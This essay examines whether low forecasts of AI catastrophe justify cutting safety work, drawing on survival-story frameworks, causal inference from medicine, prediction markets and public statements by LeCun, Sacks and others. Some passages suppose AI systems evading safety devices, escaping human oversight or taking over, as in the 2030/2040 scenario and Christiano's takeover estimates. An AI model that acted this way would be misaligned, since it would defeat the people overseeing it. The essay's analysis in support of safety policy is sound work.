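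Some of the changes in AI that Ord describes would also outlast a cut in safety effort, while others depend on that effort continuing. The leading systems used to be game-playing agents with no information about human values. They were replaced by language models, which are trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, though developers still have to get them to act on it. Safety budgets did not cause that shift, so cutting them would not reverse it. Ord also welcomed the first international declaration on AI safety and the founding of government safety institutes, but these lower the risk only while governments maintain them. He thought the race between the largest technology companies had made matters worse, and he saw no clear direction overall.

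It isn't always obvious which kind of reduction a forecaster has in mind. One reason Ord did not rate the existential risk from nuclear war higher was that scientists knew of no way for a war with current arsenals to cause extinction. That reason depended on the size of the arsenals, which had been shrinking since 1986 with the help of treaties. By 2024 he thought they would probably grow again. A forecaster who takes the size of a danger as given may be relying on earlier mitigation without noticing it.

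### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a more systematic way to find out what a low estimate depends on. They ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive the next few thousand years of AI. By survival they mean avoiding extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They identify four "survival stories", which place very different demands on people:

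| Survival story | Why humanity survives | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Very little |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful | Agree on a ban and enforce it, perhaps after a serious accident |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goals that lead it to destroy humanity | Improve alignment methods, and perhaps treat AI systems as partners |
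| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable AI that wants to destroy humanity | Build the tools for this and prevent accidents |

The four are successive layers of protection, so humanity survives unless all of them fail. The overall risk is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each layer an even chance of holding gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. A strong optimist who gives each a 90 percent chance of holding gets 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand, a level of confidence that Cappelen and colleagues find unreasonable.

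Suppose society stops working on bans, alignment and oversight, and all three layers then fail. The strong optimist's risk rises from one in ten thousand to one in ten, because only the scientific barriers are left. Another forecaster might reach one in ten thousand by being 99.99 percent sure of those barriers and giving the other layers no chance of working. In that case, stopping the work would not change the risk. A politician could cite either forecaster, since both would publish the same estimate.

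Of the four stories, the technical plateau most clearly supports cutting safety effort, but it has become harder to believe as AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. Even a forecaster who believes in it might want to keep some safety work, since weaker AI can still spread misinformation or fail in ways that hurt people.

Alignment is a less certain case, because it might turn out to be easy. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. If the strong optimist's alignment layer kept its 90 percent chance without special effort, the cut would raise the risk to 1 percent instead of 10. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they don't consider alignment hopeless, only that there is a real chance it will fail at some point over thousands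 of years. The disagreement matters for budgets because someone who expects alignment to need little work has much less reason to fear a cut than someone who expects it to succeed through hard work.

Cappelen and colleagues add in a footnote that decision-makers may need the probability of doom for each safety strategy instead of a single overall figure.

### What if the effort does little?

Cutting safety effort is harmless if the effort wasn't reducing the hazard, even when the hazard is large, and nobody can rule this out for AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, observes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that there may be a limit to what any amount of effort can achieve, because protective measures depend on fallible bottlenecks, such as the people who supervise an AI system. The paper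 accepts that some ordinary measures are valuable, such as an effective antiviral if an AI system were about to infect someone with a dangerous virus.

A reader who is unsure whether safety effort works, and thinks the two worked cases are equally likely, should expect a cut to raise the risk by 2.5 percentage points, the average of 5 and 0. If a catastrophe would cause a $10 trillion loss, the cut would have to save more than $250 billion to be worthwhile. To justify a cut that saves much less, the reader would need evidence that the effort doesn't work, which a low headline estimate doesn't provide.

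Safety effort could even increase the risk. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the device and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have stopped in time. *AI Safety* raises the related worry that some mitigation encourages companies to develop powerful systems faster.

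If such effects were large, a cut could make the world safer. But Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should allow accidents. Preventing any one accident avoids its direct harm and may hardly change the chance of a ban. They propose preparing to turn an accident into support for a ban, which would also take effort. This is an argument for moving resources from one kind of mitigation to another, and it doesn't depend on a low estimate.

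### The last dollar of effort

A more modest proposal would keep most safety work and trim the least useful part. Returns to effort usually diminish, as Shah assumed in his estimates. In Jones's baseline, spending the first 5 percent of GDP lowers extinction risk by about 0.15 percentage points. Raising spending from 25 to 30 percent lowers it by less than 0.03 points.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to companies that use AI agents, drawing on Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result about information security. Under broad assumptions, the best security budget is at most about 37 percent of the expected loss it protects against, and often far less, because the last vulnerabilities are the most expensive to remove.

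If this rule carried over to AI catastrophes, it would give a government a reason to limit its safety budget. With a loss of $10 trillion and a 6 percent risk without the effort, the expected loss is $600 billion and the spending ceiling is about $220 billion. Under the rule, a society spending $400 billion to bring the risk down to 1 percent should trim its budget but not abolish the program, which reduces the expected loss by $500 billion. The rule must use the expected loss *without* protection. Using the published 1.5 percent would lower the ceiling to about $55 billion, repeating the mistake of reading an all-things-considered estimate as a reduced-effort one.

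A series of small cuts to safety effort needs more care. In a commentary on the survival-stories paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh distinguishes decisive risks, which strike all at once, from accumulative ones, which build up slowly. As Cappelen and colleagues summarize the difficulty, each development in AI may raise an accumulative risk only slightly. The same can be true of cuts. Twenty cuts that each raise the risk by a quarter of a percentage point could each look negligible, but together they would add the 5 points of the worked example. The official who approves the twentieth should compare the risk with what it was before the first.

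### When the cut falls on something else

A politician might reply that the low estimate depends on companies' engineering, whereas the proposed cut affects only regulation. This is a good answer if the forecaster expects companies to fix their systems for commercial reasons and expects regulators to achieve nothing, because abolishing the regulator would then not change the estimate.

A measure that contributes only a small share of the total safety can still matter a lot as a backup. Suppose that engineering would fail to prevent a catastrophe in 10 percent of possible futures, and that regulators would catch nine in ten of those failures. The risk is then 1 percent. Engineering prevents a catastrophe in 90 percent of futures and regulation in only 9 percent, but abolishing regulation would raise the risk tenfold, to 10 percent.

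How much a backup adds depends on whether it fails at the same times as the main protection. If regulators rely on the companies' own tests, a flaw in those tests will mislead both, and regulators will catch far fewer than nine in ten failures. This strengthens the politician's case. But companies may do careful engineering partly to satisfy regulators, in which case abolishing the regulator would weaken the engineering too. The politician therefore needs to know what the forecaster expects of engineers after the regulator has gone.

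Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument about research. Its supporters say that AI is dangerous only when combined with human failings such as recklessness, poor foresight or malice. They add that society already has other reasons to guard against those failings, so it has little need to pay for work on superintelligence or AI takeover as well. The reply is that ordinary precautions might depend on this specialized research, because people who haven't studied the extreme scenarios may not know which failings are dangerous.

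### High estimates that assume no response

People can make the opposite mistake of treating a high estimate that assumes little or no response as a forecast. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent, for example, assumes that development proceeds at full speed and governments don't regulate it, which a headline announcing a 75 percent chance of catastrophe would leave out. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the probability falls to 8 percent under a rule that makes the company devote all its computing power to safety research for a time before resuming development, provided that the research is productive enough for the rule to work. The 8 percent isn't a forecast either, since it assumes that a government adopts and enforces the rule.

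Christiano's estimate of an 80 to 90 percent chance of eventual AI takeover assumes that nobody ever makes any effort to prevent it, and it can be misused in the same way. The RCP8.5 climate pathway could be too. Ord notes that many of the more dire climate predictions used RCP8.5, although by 2024 the world was heading for somewhere between the two lowest of the four original pathways.

The method behind the survival stories has a milder form of this danger. As Vredenburgh describes it, a decision-maker starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then looks for ways humanity could be saved. If the decision-maker overlooks one, the risk estimate will be too high. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, therefore treats the result as an upper bound. Dung's example of an overlooked possibility is a world with many superhuman AI systems. Cappelen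 and colleagues accept this as a fifth survival story, in which the aligned systems might hold the others in check. They agree that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much.

A high estimate doesn't justify more effort on its own, just as a low one doesn't justify less, because neither shows how much effort changes the risk. If the risk is 75 percent whatever people do, more spending on prevention won't reduce it. An estimate that assumes no response also shouldn't be quoted as a forecast, because it will look like a false alarm if people respond and prevent the catastrophe, a problem known as the preparedness paradox.

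### When the inference holds

A low estimate supports a cut when it would still be low after the cut. The forecaster may have estimated the risk with those measures reduced, or may be optimistic for reasons that don't depend on them, such as confidence in a scientific barrier or evidence that the measures have no effect. The estimate must also cover the kind of catastrophe and the period that the decision-maker cares about, and the remaining protections must work without the ones that were cut. The savings must exceed the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the expected rise in risk, which should account for the chance that the forecaster has underrated the effort. If the cut would disband teams that nobody could reassemble in time, the savings must also make up for the lost chance to reverse it. A government may meet these conditions for one program but not another, so it has to apply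 them to each cut separately and to the whole package.

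## The risk observed with a cut and the risk caused by a cut

To compare the risk with and without a cut in safety effort, a government needs to know how the cut itself would change the risk. Even an accurate forecast of what happens when effort is low can give the wrong answer to that question. The clearest known example comes from medicine.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and save money by treating low-risk ones as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyzes one of its datasets. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 percent died, and includes 46 facts about each, such as age, heart rate and chest X-ray results.

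One system in the project produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average for pneumonia. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. Doctors who used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients who needed intensive care to survive.

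The project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose reasoning nobody could inspect. The researchers knew how to correct the asthma error, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what similar errors the networks had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the same data, and it again rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that patients with the latter two conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care.

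Ordinary accuracy tests don't catch the problem, because the patients in the test data received the same care as those in the training data. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) points out that the model works well for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get. An all-things-considered estimate of AI risk is similarly useful to an investor or an insurer whose decisions won't change how much safety work people do. A government deciding whether to cut that work is more like the doctor, because its decision could change the risk being estimated.

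Some psychiatrists have dismissed prediction models as futile or harmful if they don't identify causes. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, call this overstated, because such models are meant only to predict how likely an outcome is for a given person.

### Medical risks with and without treatment

A patient's "risk" can mean several things if the patient may start treatment later. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four meanings, using records of 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis for kidney failure. During the study, 749 of them received a kidney transplant. The table gives the four ten-year risks for a 50-year-old and the nearest equivalent of each for AI.

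| Name | What it measures | Ten-year figure | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Death, if surgeons go on performing transplants as in recent years | 43% | All-things-considered estimate |
| Hypothetical | Death, if nobody receives a transplant | 59–62% | Reduced-effort estimate with one kind of mitigation removed |
| While untreated | Death before receiving a transplant | 34% | Chance of a catastrophe before a particular safeguard is in place |
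| Composite | Either death or a transplant | 95% | Chance of either a catastrophe or an emergency shutdown |

Treating the 43 percent as the risk without transplants would understate that risk by 16 to 19 percentage points. Only the hypothetical figure can inform a decision about the treatment itself, because the other three hold only while doctors keep allocating transplants as before. In the hypothetical case, patients lose only transplants and stay on dialysis. A government deciding whether to close one AI safety program similarly needs an estimate of the risk without that program but with the other protections still in place.

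Later work extends the hypothetical figure to any treatment plan. *Prediction Under Interventions* (Keogh and Van Geloven, 2024) defines a prediction under intervention as an estimate of what a person's risk would be if they followed a particular treatment strategy. A current-effort estimate is a prediction of this kind, where the strategy is to keep mitigation at today's level. Risk under usual treatment is different because doctors usually do more for patients who get worse, just as governments may do more if AI becomes more alarming.

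Treatment that starts after the prediction is easy to overlook. British doctors use a model called QRISK3, which predicts heart attacks and strokes over ten years, to help decide who should take statins. Its developers ignored statins that people began taking during those ten years. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) explains that a person can therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people started treatment in time. *Invited Commentary* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) calls this "treatment drop-in". The tournament forecasters who expected regulation once AI became a risk were similarly including a later intervention in their estimates.

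To estimate the hypothetical risk from records, researchers must assume that they have measured everything that influenced both who got treated and who died, and that they have seen enough untreated patients of each type. AI forecasters have no records of comparable societies with and without safety work, so they have to rely on judgment. Estimates of the hypothetical risk are also hard to check. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of cardiovascular risk in New Zealand, notes that researchers can't simply compare such estimates with observed data, as they would with an ordinary forecast.

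### When protection looks harmful

The asthma patients looked safe because their treatment worked. Treatment can also look harmful, because doctors give it to people who are already in danger.

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues give an example from PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, has normal blood pressure and takes medication to lower it, the model predicts an 11 percent risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the entry for medication lowers the predicted risk to 8 percent. This is no reason for her to stop taking the pills, because doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk and which the model left out.

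The 8 percent is a *conditional probability*, P(event | condition), which is the chance of an event among the cases in which a condition happens to hold. The woman needs an *interventional probability*, P(event | do(condition)), which is the chance of the event if someone brings the condition about, whatever else is true. A confounder is a variable that affects both the condition and the event, such as her earlier high blood pressure, and it can make the two probabilities differ.

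People may also put more effort into AI safety when AI is more dangerous. Suppose that AI is either safe or dangerous, and a forecaster considers the two equally likely. Over the coming years, society will learn something about which is true, and the probability that it cuts its safety effort is 80 percent if AI is safe and 10 percent if AI is dangerous. A catastrophe can happen only if AI is dangerous, and then its probability is 10 percent with a cut and 2 percent without.

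| World | Effort | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Cut | 0.40 | 0% | 0% |
| Safe | Kept | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| Dangerous | Cut | 0.05 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Dangerous | Kept | 0.45 | 2% | 0.9% |
| All | | 1.00 | | 1.4% |

Society cuts its safety effort in 45 percent of futures, and the risk of catastrophe in those futures is 0.5% / 0.45, or about 1.1 percent. In the other 55 percent, the risk is 0.9% / 0.55, or about 1.6 percent. Cutting looks safer, although in this example a cut never prevents a catastrophe and sometimes causes one.

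The interventional risk of a cut is the risk if someone imposes the cut in both worlds, which is 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 10% = 5%. If someone keeps the effort going in both worlds, the risk is 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 2% = 1%, so the cut makes a catastrophe five times as likely.

The two calculations use the same risks within each world and differ only in how they weight the worlds:

P(catastrophe | cut) = Σ P(world | cut) × P(catastrophe | cut, world)

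P(catastrophe | do(cut)) = Σ P(world) × P(catastrophe | cut, world)

Only one in nine of the futures with a cut is dangerous, so if society makes a cut, that is evidence that the world is a safe one. But the cut itself doesn't make a dangerous world safe.

A forecaster who answers "What is the risk if regulation is repealed?" with 1.1 percent may therefore be accurate. But if a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a legislator who compared the 1.1 percent with the 1.6 percent would conclude that repeal reduces the expected loss by about $50 billion, when repeal would increase it by $400 billion.

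The headline estimate of 1.4 percent is an average of the two conditional figures. A reader who knows it, the chance of a cut and the conditional risk without a cut can work backward to the conditional risk with one, which is 1.1 percent, not 5 percent.

Good evidence that AI is safe would still reduce the estimated risk added by a cut. Suppose the legislator has the same evidence as the people who make cuts in this example, and so thinks there is only a one in nine chance that AI is dangerous. The risk is then 1.1 percent with a cut and 0.2 percent without one. The cut adds 0.9 percentage points instead of 4, which the savings might justify, but it still multiplies the risk by five.

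Conditional figures can also make safety effort look more valuable than it is. Suppose reckless governments tend to cut safety effort and also do other dangerous things, such as rushing AI into weapons. The risk is 10 percent under a reckless government and 2 percent under a careful one, and the cut doesn't change either figure. If each kind of government is equally likely, and 80 percent of reckless ones and 10 percent of careful ones make the cut, the conditional risk is about 9 percent with a cut and 3.5 percent without.

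Christiano's 2023 discussion includes an estimate of more than 95 percent, assuming that governance fails. This estimate may be high partly for a similar reason, since failed governance is also a sign that the problem is hard.

### Can betting markets reveal causes?

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using conditional prediction markets to make decisions, a system he calls futarchy. In these markets, people bet on what will happen if someone takes a certain action, and get their money back if nobody takes it. A company might run one market on its share price if it fires its chief executive and another on the price if it doesn't, then choose the option with the higher forecast. Critics and defenders have argued for years about whether the market prices show what the decision would cause.

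*Prediction market does not imply causation*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, discusses a market on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The implied probability was 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4 percent if it didn't. A no-fly zone could lead to war by bringing NATO and Russian aircraft into conflict, and Dynomight thinks this probably explains the difference. But the market price also reflects what a declaration would reveal, which is that NATO's leaders are more aggressive than people had thought and might start a war in some other way.

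The outcome can also cause the decision. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding a climate treaty, the treaty will tend to accompany high emissions even if it doesn't affect them. Specifying that the outcome comes some years after the decision removes this problem, but not the problem of aggressive leaders.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), Dynomight imagines markets on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organizers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for each contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refund the bets on the other coin.

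Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads. But if traders expect to learn before the market closes whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails, they will bid far more than 59 cents for a coin B contract. Someone who buys one for 70 cents makes 30 cents if the coin always lands heads. If it always lands tails, the contract's price collapses, the organizers flip coin A instead, and the buyer gets the 70 cents back. Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran the experiment. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, reports that the price of coin B rose to about 90 percent.

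The newsletter still describes the flaw as avoidable and compares it to gerrymandering, which is a real problem for republics but not a reason to give up on them. Hanson takes a similar view in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. He accepts that the coin prices were badly biased and says it would be a mistake to base decisions on a naive reading of them. He attributes the bias to new information coming out after traders set the price but before someone decides. He suggests announcing the decision just before making it and letting people with inside information trade. If the timing is uncertain, the market can include "wait" as a third option each time a decision is possible.

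In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson states that the conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision-maker uses information that the market price doesn't reflect. The two-worlds example meets this condition: society cuts its effort much more often in safe worlds, so when it decides, it must know something that the forecaster doesn't. If the legislature voted on the same evidence the forecaster used, the two estimates would be the same.

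Hanson's remedies might work for a vote next week, but they help much less with long-range forecasts of AI risk. A forecaster who estimates the risk by 2100 "if regulation is weak" is answering decades before governments make most of the relevant decisions. In the meantime, governments will learn a great deal about AI, and their choices will depend on what they learn. Hanson says to avoid this order of events.

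### Deciding at random

Making the decision at random is a surer way to break its link with other facts about the world. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely, using the market prices if they seem helpful. On a 20, the bets stand and the decision is made by coin flip. Traders make money only by predicting what follows a random decision, so they have no reason to consider what the decision would reveal about the person making it.

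Economists and computer scientists who study how to reward honest forecasts have reached a similar conclusion. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, observes that once someone has chosen an action, nobody can check the forecasts for the alternatives, so an expert may gain by giving misleading forecasts that steer the choice. Choosing partly at random can restore the incentive for honesty, but the decision-maker must then sometimes take an action that forecasters consider worse. To avoid this, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes rewarding experts for predicting observable stand-ins for each action's consequences, so that their rewards no longer depend on the decision.

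Hanson's less demanding version is to randomly reject about 5 percent of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, but the estimates of what happens with one could still be biased. If the change is the repeal of an AI safety law, the estimate the legislature most needs, the risk after repeal, could still be biased.

Legislatures are unlikely to decide at random whether to keep their main AI safety law, and a prediction market on human extinction couldn't pay the people who bet on it correctly. Governments could randomize smaller decisions, such as which AI models get an extra round of outside testing, and learn how many dangerous faults the testing finds. But to estimate the risk of catastrophe itself, they will have to ask people, so the wording of the question matters.

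### Wording the condition

"What is the risk if regulation is repealed?" leaves forecasters to imagine why a government would repeal it. Many will picture a future in which AI has turned out to be harmless, and some will picture a reckless government. A better question supplies a reason that has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is:

> Suppose a court strikes down the law next January because of a procedural error. Companies and other governments are free to respond. What is the chance of a catastrophe by 2050?

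The forecaster should also answer the same question for the case where a court upholds the law. The difference between the two answers is an estimate of the effect of repeal.

A very close vote can serve the same purpose as the court. Hanson has suggested election markets in which bets count only if the result is nearly tied, because chance then largely decides the winner. Dynomight agrees that this is a good idea but warns that a close result can have effects of its own, such as riots over a disputed election. A court ruling could also have side effects, so the question should use an event that would change little besides the law.

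The question has to specify whether other people may react, because companies might become more or less careful once the law is gone. It should also avoid holding fixed anything that repeal would change. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues describe a case of this mistake from the Covid-19 pandemic. In a model based on the records of more than 17 million British adults, smokers appeared less likely to die of the disease than non-smokers. One likely reason is that the model compared people with the same respiratory illnesses, which left out much of the harm that smoking does by causing those illnesses. Policymakers at first read the result as evidence that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people. Asking for the risk after a testing office closes, "assuming that developers still catch dangerous faults", would hide the harm of closing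 it in the same way.

Forecasters can also separate a policy's effect from other causes. In *Mantic Monday* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander discusses markets on how the economy will do under each party. In his example, Democratic policies add 3 percentage points more to GDP than Republican ones. But an oil discovery would enrich the country and help the Republicans win, so the conditional forecasts show a gap of only about 1.4 points. He proposes a second set of markets in which people bet on what the first set's prices will be on the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether there is oil, and averaging over the two possibilities restores the full 3 points.

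The same method works in the two-worlds example. If everyone will know which world they are in just before the decision, the estimated risk with a cut will then be 0 percent in the safe world and 10 percent in the dangerous one, which average 5 percent today. Without a cut, the estimates will be 0 and 2 percent, which average 1 percent. Alexander acknowledges that the method fails if the decision still depends on something the bettors don't know. Forecasters can use the method without a market by stating how likely they think it is that AI is dangerous, then giving the risk with and without the cut in each case. Readers can then do the averaging.

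## Cases in which low risk was cited against protection

Forecasters can separate the risk that a cut in safety effort would cause from the risk that would only accompany it, but people arguing about AI policy in public seldom do. A speaker says that the danger is remote or exaggerated, gives a reason, and opposes some rule. The argument undermines itself if the rule helps to produce whatever the speaker finds reassuring.

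Three prominent statements about AI are not clear cases of citing low risk as a reason to reduce the protection that keeps it low. The US Supreme Court's 2013 decision on the Voting Rights Act comes much closer. The US government's withdrawal of its main finding on greenhouse gases contains this mistake in some places but not in others.

### Yann LeCun on human agency

LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on social media in 2023 that AI was a less likely cause of human extinction than most others, "because we have agency in this". People decide which AI systems to build and how, but not whether an asteroid heads for Earth.

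That June he also rejected regulation that would stall AI development. Taylor (2023) reported in Fortune that he thought it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key". He compared human-level AI, which nobody had invented yet, to the turbojet, which engineers eventually made "incredibly reliable and safe".

Some of LeCun's optimism does not depend on protection. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that there is "no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over". If he is right, intelligence alone won't make machines seek power, however much developers spend on safety. But he also expects developers to give AI systems guardrails, which he considers easier to design than people suggest because the task is "somewhat similar to designing laws for people".

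LeCun's low estimate of the risk assumes that AI systems will have guardrails, so a company that cited it as a reason not to build any would undermine the estimate it relied on. LeCun himself opposed laws that hold back research. His position resembles that of the politician who wants to abolish a regulator and leave the engineers alone. It is consistent with his estimate if engineers would build equally good guardrails without legal pressure.

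His two comparisons leave some doubt about that. Manufacturers had commercial reasons to make jet engines safe, but governments also certify engines before airlines can use them, and public investigators study crashes. Laws for people work partly because police and courts enforce them. It is also unclear who "we" are. People can respond to the danger by passing laws to slow AI development, so someone who opposes all such laws can't count them as part of the agency that keeps the risk low. LeCun's estimate relies on human action, though perhaps not on law, and he didn't explain how much he expected law to contribute.

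### David Sacks on competition between companies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in a post on August 9, 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the whole post in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

The narratives Sacks had in mind begin with a rapid takeoff, in which the leading AI model improves itself, surpasses its rivals and becomes a superintelligence. Sacks saw the opposite happening. The leading models had similar scores on performance tests, companies kept overtaking one another with new versions, and models were specializing in different areas. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, and open-source models offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost. He concluded that power would probably stay divided among many combinations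 of people and AI.

Sacks was more worried that government and a dominant company would combine to censor and control people, and he thought strong competition made that harder. His post proposed no specific cut in safety effort. But he was the leading technology adviser to an administration whose approach to AI Fortune (2026) described as deregulatory. According to the article, he equated arguments for better safety infrastructure with willfully abandoning the race for AI dominance.

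This reassurance rests on the claim that AI capabilities and market structure keep any company from pulling far ahead. If that is true, it would probably remain true after the government closed a safety office, so Sacks could cite it to support the closure without undermining his own argument. He would undermine it by supporting something that reduced competition, such as a merger between the two leading developers.

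One of his supporting points does depend on people taking care. He wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, that people had to prompt them heavily, and that someone had to verify the output. Companies verified output, which is a form of oversight, because unchecked output was of little use to them, and they have less reason to continue as the output improves.

Sacks acknowledged that the situation could change. He has been right so far on his narrowest point, since several companies still trade the lead more than a year later. His broader conclusion has held up less well. AI progress has exceeded nearly everyone's forecasts, as Todd's scoring of them showed, and AI agents now do long pieces of work with far less prompting than Sacks described.

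The two results are compatible because rankings measure the distance between companies, not how fast they are progressing. If all of them use AI to speed up their research, they can accelerate together without any of them pulling far ahead. Sacks argued that companies shouldn't be able to leapfrog each other during a rapid takeoff, but that follows only if one company takes off alone. A company could also be further ahead than public rankings suggest if it kept its best model for its own research.

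Even a lasting balance between companies would remove only one route to catastrophe. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took Sacks' main message to be that domination by a single model now looked far-fetched, which is a much smaller claim than "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Several competing systems could all have the same flaw, and a criminal needs only one capable model to misuse. Competition may also make companies less careful.

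Sacks left the White House post in March 2026, and by May he was making a different argument. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that AI had accounted for 75 percent of US economic growth in the first quarter, and that stopping its progress "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". This argument concerns the economic cost of restraint and doesn't rely on a low estimate of risk. A decision-maker would still have to weigh that cost against the danger. The argument also applies to a complete halt and has little bearing on cheaper measures such as testing a model before release.

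### Narayanan and Kapoor on unreliable probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore probabilities of human extinction from AI, whether high or low. They don't offer a low estimate themselves.

They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a skeptic. The first is past data, which works for car insurance but not for an unprecedented event. The second is a reliable theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones because the system is purely physical, whereas the risk from AI depends on technology and government. The third is personal judgment, but judgments differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put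 the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower.

A good track record doesn't solve the problem, as a thought experiment in the essay demonstrates. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. The other also knows it, but never gives a figure below 1 percent and so overstates every very small risk. With a lower limit of ε on the second forecaster's figures, the average difference between their scores is only about ε² under the logarithmic rule, a standard method of scoring forecasts. Random variation in the scores hides a difference that small until the number of forecasts reaches roughly

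N ≈ 1/ε⁴

For a limit of 1 percent, that is about a hundred million forecasts. Nobody will ever have such a record, so it is practically impossible to tell from past performance whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor government policies that would help on balance even if the extinction risk were negligible. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

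Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on a risk estimate, so their argument isn't a self-undermining use of one. If they are right, a politician can't cite the superforecasters' 0.38 percent against regulation any more than an activist can cite 10 percent in favor of it. But their essay examines why forecasters might overestimate the risk and sets aside reasons why they might underestimate it. They explain that people were using high estimates to justify limits on freedom, so those people had the burden of proof. They would scrutinize underestimates in the same way if anyone used a low estimate to argue for restrictive policies.

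That rule misses the case of someone who uses a low estimate to remove a protection. Repealing a safety law restricts nobody, so someone proposing repeal would carry no special burden, even though other people would bear the added risk. A reader made a related objection in the comments, that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see what supports the essay's confident claim that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make things worse.

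Narayanan and Kapoor's calm about AI also depends partly on continued effort. *AI as Normal Technology*, their longer essay from 2025, centers its policy proposals on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm of any kind. Resilience is a form of mitigation, so a government that quoted their view that AI is a normal technology and then cut spending on resilience would remove part of the basis for their position.

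Another reader's comment illustrates self-undermining use with the example of a large asteroid heading for Earth. Someone certain that people would divert the asteroid could put the chance of extinction at about zero, but that estimate would not be a reason to leave the asteroid alone.

The same reader doubts that anyone can define the risk from AI without mitigation. Unlike an asteroid, AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions. Christiano had the same trouble saying what "no effort" would mean. The problem is smaller for a particular cut, such as closing one testing office, because assessing it doesn't require imagining a world in which nobody tries to make AI safe.

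### *Shelby County v. Holder*

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some US states and counties with a history of racial discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. This requirement, known as preclearance, covered most of the South. A formula based on data from the 1960s and 1970s determined where it applied. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula by five votes to four, and preclearance has been almost entirely unused since.

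Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, relied heavily on evidence that conditions had improved. In Mississippi, 6.7 percent of eligible Black residents were registered to vote in 1965. By 2004 it was 76.1 percent, higher than for white residents. Federal officials had objected to 14.2 percent of proposed changes in the first decade of preclearance, but to 0.16 percent in the decade before Congress renewed it in 2006. Roberts concluded that Congress could not keep using conditions that no longer existed as grounds for treating some states differently.

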